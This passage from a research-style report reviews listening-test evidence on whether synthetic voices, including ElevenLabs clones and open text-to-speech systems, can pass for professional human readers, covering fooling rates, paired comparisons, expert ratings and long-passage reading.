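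Chen and colleagues claimed parity only on these two collections, and testing on them does not compare a machine with a voice actor. Of the systems from Tacotron 2 onwards, developers had compared only Tacotron 2 side by side with a professional reader, and the raters preferred the human. None of the developers recruited expert listeners or asked anyone to pick out the human recording from a pair.

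## ElevenLabs and independent listening tests

Since 2023, many of the most convincing synthetic voices have come from companies that sell speech as a service. The best known, ElevenLabs, opened its first product to the public in January 2023. Customers uploaded a recording of someone talking, about 30 seconds long according to the investment research firm Sacra, and got a voice clone that would read any text.

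The company's Multilingual v2 model followed that August, and an early "alpha" version of Eleven v3 came out in June 2025. The technology site The Decoder lists its main additions as more than 70 languages, a dialogue mode for any number of speakers, and audio tags, which are stage directions typed into the text, such as "whispers" or "sighs". ElevenLabs took v3 out of alpha on 2 February 2026. The main evidence of quality in the company's announcement, Reeve's *Eleven v3 is Now Generally Available*, is that users preferred the new version to the alpha 72% of the time. That compares two versions of the model, so it doesn't show how close either is to a human voice. The company also previewed a successor, v4, at a summit in Warsaw, and XYZ's *ElevenLabs wants AI to sound human* reports that v4 can whisper and sing.

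### What cloning and audio tags changed

Google trained Tacotron 2 on more than 24 hours of one professional's speech. With cloning, a developer can start from a short sample of any good reader. The model tends to copy the speaker's manner along with the voice. However, King (2026) points out in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that the user can't choose which features it keeps. Simon King is a professor of speech processing at Edinburgh and has led the Blizzard Challenge since 2007.

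Controlling delivery is harder. A speaker might stress any one of the three words in King's example, "I like apples". A system that learns the average of the three readings produces one that no person would give, and for years this made synthetic speech sound flat. Newer systems pick one plausible reading at random. Their speech is livelier but less predictable, so users often generate several versions and keep the best.

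Audio tags let the user steer that choice, which again raises the question of human help. A person who decides where to put a whisper has done part of the actor's job. But actors also take direction, and a well-funded lab could probably have a language model write the tags.

Current systems also make some mistakes that older ones didn't. Many have dropped the hand-built text analysis that earlier commercial systems used, and King gives the example of "Wed 1st" read as "wed first". According to Sacra, ElevenLabs cut its internal error rate on this problem from 15.3% in the alpha of v3 to 4.9% in the full release, across 27 categories of text in eight languages. A professional wouldn't leave such a mistake in a recording, so a single one could reveal that the voice is synthetic.

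### Tests with ordinary listeners

The best independent result for synthetic speech comes from Varadhan and colleagues, whose fooling-rate study included ElevenLabs and a competitor, PlayHT. The researchers cloned the voices of two professional actors from Expresso, a collection of expressive conversational speech, and played listeners one clip at a time. Listeners took the ElevenLabs clones for human 69.9% of the time and the PlayHT clones 71.5%, against 70.7% for the actors themselves. These differences are well within the margins of error of about 4 points. The best open-source system, F5-TTS, scored only 50.3%.

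In a smaller test, 15 listeners also marked what had made them suspicious. They cited a "digital" voice quality in 36% of judgements of open-source systems, compared with 9% for the commercial systems and 7% for the humans.

Varadhan and colleagues also criticise the recordings that developers usually test against. More than a fifth of the time, listeners doubted that the speakers in these recordings were human, which the researchers attribute partly to monotonous reading. Matching such recordings is therefore not much of an achievement, and the comparison can be misleading. For example, raters in the developers' own test preferred StyleTTS 2 to the LJSpeech narrator, but in the fooling-rate test, listeners judged it human 61% of the time on that material, compared with 78% for the narrator.

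Dull reading can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Expresso actors were livelier and listeners doubted them even more often. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found another cause, which is that hearing convincing synthetic voices apparently makes people more suspicious of real ones. In October 2024 they played British listeners 40 human voices mixed with 40 ElevenLabs voices, one sentence from each. When the synthetic voices were generic voices that the software invented to match a given age, sex and accent, listeners called the real people human 81% of the time. When the synthetic voices were clones, a different group of listeners called the same human recordings human only 62% of the time.

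The clones passed for human 58% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 62% for real voices. In a further experiment that mixed cloned, generic and real voices, the clones passed 70% of the time and the real voices 72%. The generic voices passed much less often, at 41% in their own experiment and 39% in the mixed one.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, got a less favourable result for ElevenLabs' cloning tool. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans and asked 300 listeners to judge whether individual clips, half of them genuine, were real or cloned. Listeners judged the voice to be real in 39% of trials with clones and 67% of trials with genuine recordings.

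The table gives the results for ElevenLabs voices. The last column is the share of correct answers in a test with equal numbers of real and synthetic clips.

| Voices tested | Real voices called human | ElevenLabs voices called human | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones of two voice actors (Varadhan and colleagues) | 71% | 70% | 50% |
| Clones, tested without generic voices (Lavan and colleagues) | 62% | 58% | 52% |
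| Clones, tested alongside generic voices (Lavan and colleagues) | 72% | 70% | 51% |
| Generic voices, tested without clones (Lavan and colleagues) | 81% | 41% | 70% |
| Clones of 220 members of the public (Barrington and colleagues) | 67% | 39% | 64% |

Differences in preparation probably explain much of the gap between the two studies of ordinary people's voices. Lavan and colleagues gave the cloning tool about four minutes of each speaker, regenerated clips with audible faults, and removed breaths and background noise from both the human and synthetic recordings. Barrington and colleagues cloned each voice from answers to just two prompts and didn't report any such cleaning.

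They also included unscripted talk, which made the task easier. Every listener correctly classified six recordings. All six were real, and five were unscripted, with mouth clicks and "ums". In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 77% for unscripted clips and 57% for scripted ones. The scripted figure is more relevant to reading aloud. However, the unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of being unscripted.

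None of the real speakers in these two studies was chosen for being a professional reader. Only the Expresso test compared ElevenLabs with voice actors, and it used two voices, short clips and untrained listeners. All of these results predate the full release of v3, so they may understate what ElevenLabs can do now.

Researchers can study open systems more thoroughly because anyone can download them and run them on the same texts. In *TTSDS2*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025) had 200 British and American listeners rate 20 open cloning systems released between 2022 and 2024, to check an automatic measure of speech quality against human opinion. Real speech got a MOS of 3.70 and the best system, E2-TTS, got 3.41, a gap well outside the margins of error.

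Developers had reported that seven of these systems scored level with real speech or above it, but most of these claims did not hold with different listeners and texts. In the new test's side-by-side comparisons, only one system, Vevo, matched real speech, with a CMOS of +0.08 and a margin of 0.18. MaskGCT was borderline at −0.17, and StyleTTS 2 scored −0.66. Some of the drop is due to harder material, since the test included YouTube clips and children's conversation as well as audiobooks.

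### Picking the human from a pair

The most demanding recent test is of Qwen3-TTS, an open system from the Chinese company Alibaba. In October 2026, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, in *Beyond the Benchmark*, played three listeners a real recording and a clone saying the same words, in random order, and asked which was real. The listeners could replay both as often as they liked. All three were entry-level annotators, chosen so that familiarity with the faults of synthetic speech wouldn't affect their answers.

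Listeners judged each system on 100 pairs drawn from recordings of meetings. They chose the Qwen3-TTS clone in 35.6% of rounds when the system worked from a numerical summary of the speaker's voice, and in 27.0% when it worked from a sample recording with its transcript. Both figures are well below the 50% expected from guessing, so listeners could clearly hear a difference. The three older systems fooled them in only 1% to 9% of rounds.

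Afterwards the annotators described the cues they had used. All three mentioned background sounds, such as other people talking, which were present only in the real recordings. Two mentioned breathing and microphone noise. All three also noticed that real speakers change speed within a sentence and pause where the punctuation suggests, while clones usually keep a steady pace. Two found clones of acted dialogue emotionally flatter than the originals.

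Listeners couldn't use background chatter to identify a voice actor recorded in a quiet studio, so these fooling rates are probably lower than a studio comparison would give. The synthetic speech's steady pace and weaker emotion are more serious problems, because varying pace and emotion is a large part of an actor's skill. Baroudi and colleagues also ran the comparison on audiobook speech, but with an AI model as the judge instead of people.

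F5-TTS's results depended heavily on the test. Listeners took it for human in half of Varadhan and colleagues' clips of conversational speech, which they heard one at a time. When they could compare it with a real meeting recording, they mistook it for the human recording once in a hundred rounds. Nobody has published an equivalent paired test of ElevenLabs against a voice actor, so its tie on single clips might not hold in a direct comparison.

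### Expert listeners

King explains that researchers rarely publish experts' listening results because the experts are most often a system's own developers, who are biased. The main exception is the Blizzard Challenge, which recruits speech experts as one of its listener groups.

In 2019, when the Blizzard Challenge used Chinese, the experts rated one system as natural as the recorded speech, but the other groups of listeners didn't. In 2021 the language was Spanish, and the human recordings came from a professional speaker. Microsoft's entry, described in *DelightfulTTS* (2021), got naturalness ratings that were not significantly different from the speaker's. That result pooled ratings from paid native speakers, volunteers and experts. *VRAIN-UPV MLLP's system for the Blizzard Challenge 2021* (2021), which describes another entry, explains that the experts were self-declared.

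Speech experts don't always rate synthetic speech more harshly than other listeners do. In the 2023 Blizzard Challenge, held in French, one team's system averaged 3.8 for naturalness among native-speaking experts and 3.6 among other native speakers. *Generative Adversarial Training for Text-to-Speech Synthesis Based on Raw Phonetic Input* (2023) calls this unexpected, since experts are used to spotting the faults of synthetic speech. But naturalness ratings don't show whether the experts could have told the system from a human speaker.

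The strongest evidence that text-to-speech falls short of voice actors comes from *MultiVox* (2025), which used both voice actors and expert judges. The paper presents a set of test questions for voice assistants, and the questions had to be spoken in a way that conveyed something beyond the words, such as an emotion. Ten expert annotators rated a sample of recordings from professional voice actors, ElevenLabs and an open system called CosyVoice. For naturalness, defined as human-likeness, the actors scored 4.5 out of 5, ElevenLabs 3.3 and CosyVoice 2.1. For conveying the intended cue, the scores were 4.6, 3.1 and 2.4.

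A rating can't be converted into a detection rate, but experts who heard a gap of 1.2 points in human-likeness would probably have identified the machine well over half the time. The material required more acting than a competent reading of an ordinary page does. Audio tags are meant to help with this kind of task, and the comparison dates from July 2025, seven months before the full release of v3.

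Two other expert studies are less direct. The linguists who checked clips for Bamgbose and colleagues heard some ElevenLabs speech, but no human recordings to compare it with. In *Speech Quality-Based Localization of Low-Quality Speech and Text-to-Speech Synthesis Artefacts*, Kuhlmann, Werning and colleagues (2026) asked nine speech-technology experts whether short audiobook snippets were natural, undistorted human speech. The experts accepted a high share of random five-word snippets from StyleTTS 2. They rejected far more of the snippets ranked worst by an automatic quality measure, some of which contained no speech. So a system can convince experts for a few words at a time and still produce obvious failures elsewhere.

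It isn't clear what kind of expertise would help most. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (March 2026) found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but didn't make them better at identifying it. Years of professional listening might do more. Knowing the speaker certainly helps. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which people distinguished synthetic copies of their own voices from real recordings with high accuracy, mainly by accent, rhythm and intonation. A voice actor would therefore be a very good judge of their own clone, although the milestone doesn't require a clone.

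### Whole pages and chapters

Nearly all of this evidence comes from clips of a sentence or two. King says that listening tests almost always use short, isolated sentences because listeners tire and lose attention. Some faults, such as a drifting accent, are hard to hear in such short clips. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners judged longer clips more accurately, though the effect was modest.

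A rough calculation shows how a tie on single sentences could break down over a longer reading. Lavan and colleagues measured listeners' sensitivity with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"), which is zero for someone who can't tell the two kinds of voice apart and rises as they get better at it. For clones in the mixed experiment it averaged 0.13, which means that an unbiased listener would be right about 53% of the time. Suppose that every further sentence gave an equally faint, independent clue and that the listener combined them perfectly. Sensitivity over *n* sentences would then be

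d′(n) = 0.13 × √n.

For a page of twenty sentences this gives 0.58, or about 61% correct, and for a chapter of three hundred, 2.25, or about 87%. Because the starting figure is uncertain, the result for a page could be anywhere from 53% to 70%. Listeners forget, and clues from the same voice overlap, which would lower these figures. But some faults appear only over many sentences, such as ending each one with the same falling intonation, which would raise them.

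The Blizzard Challenge used professionally read children's stories from 2016 to 2018. In 2016 the three most natural entries still worked by joining pieces of recorded speech, and by 2019, when most entries used neural networks throughout, the organisers had switched to Chinese. No published test appears to have compared a current system with a professional narrator over a whole page or chapter, with listeners who didn't know which was which. Nor does any appear to have combined expert listeners with long passages, which would settle the stricter readings of the milestone.

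Publishers' use of AI narration is no substitute for such a test, because a publisher may accept a voice that listeners recognise as synthetic if it is cheap and pleasant enough. Speech software was good enough for telephone systems in the late 1990s, when it still joined recorded fragments together. Lavan and colleagues mention that audiobook and podcast producers use generic ElevenLabs voices, the kind that listeners in their study recognised as artificial about 60% of the time.
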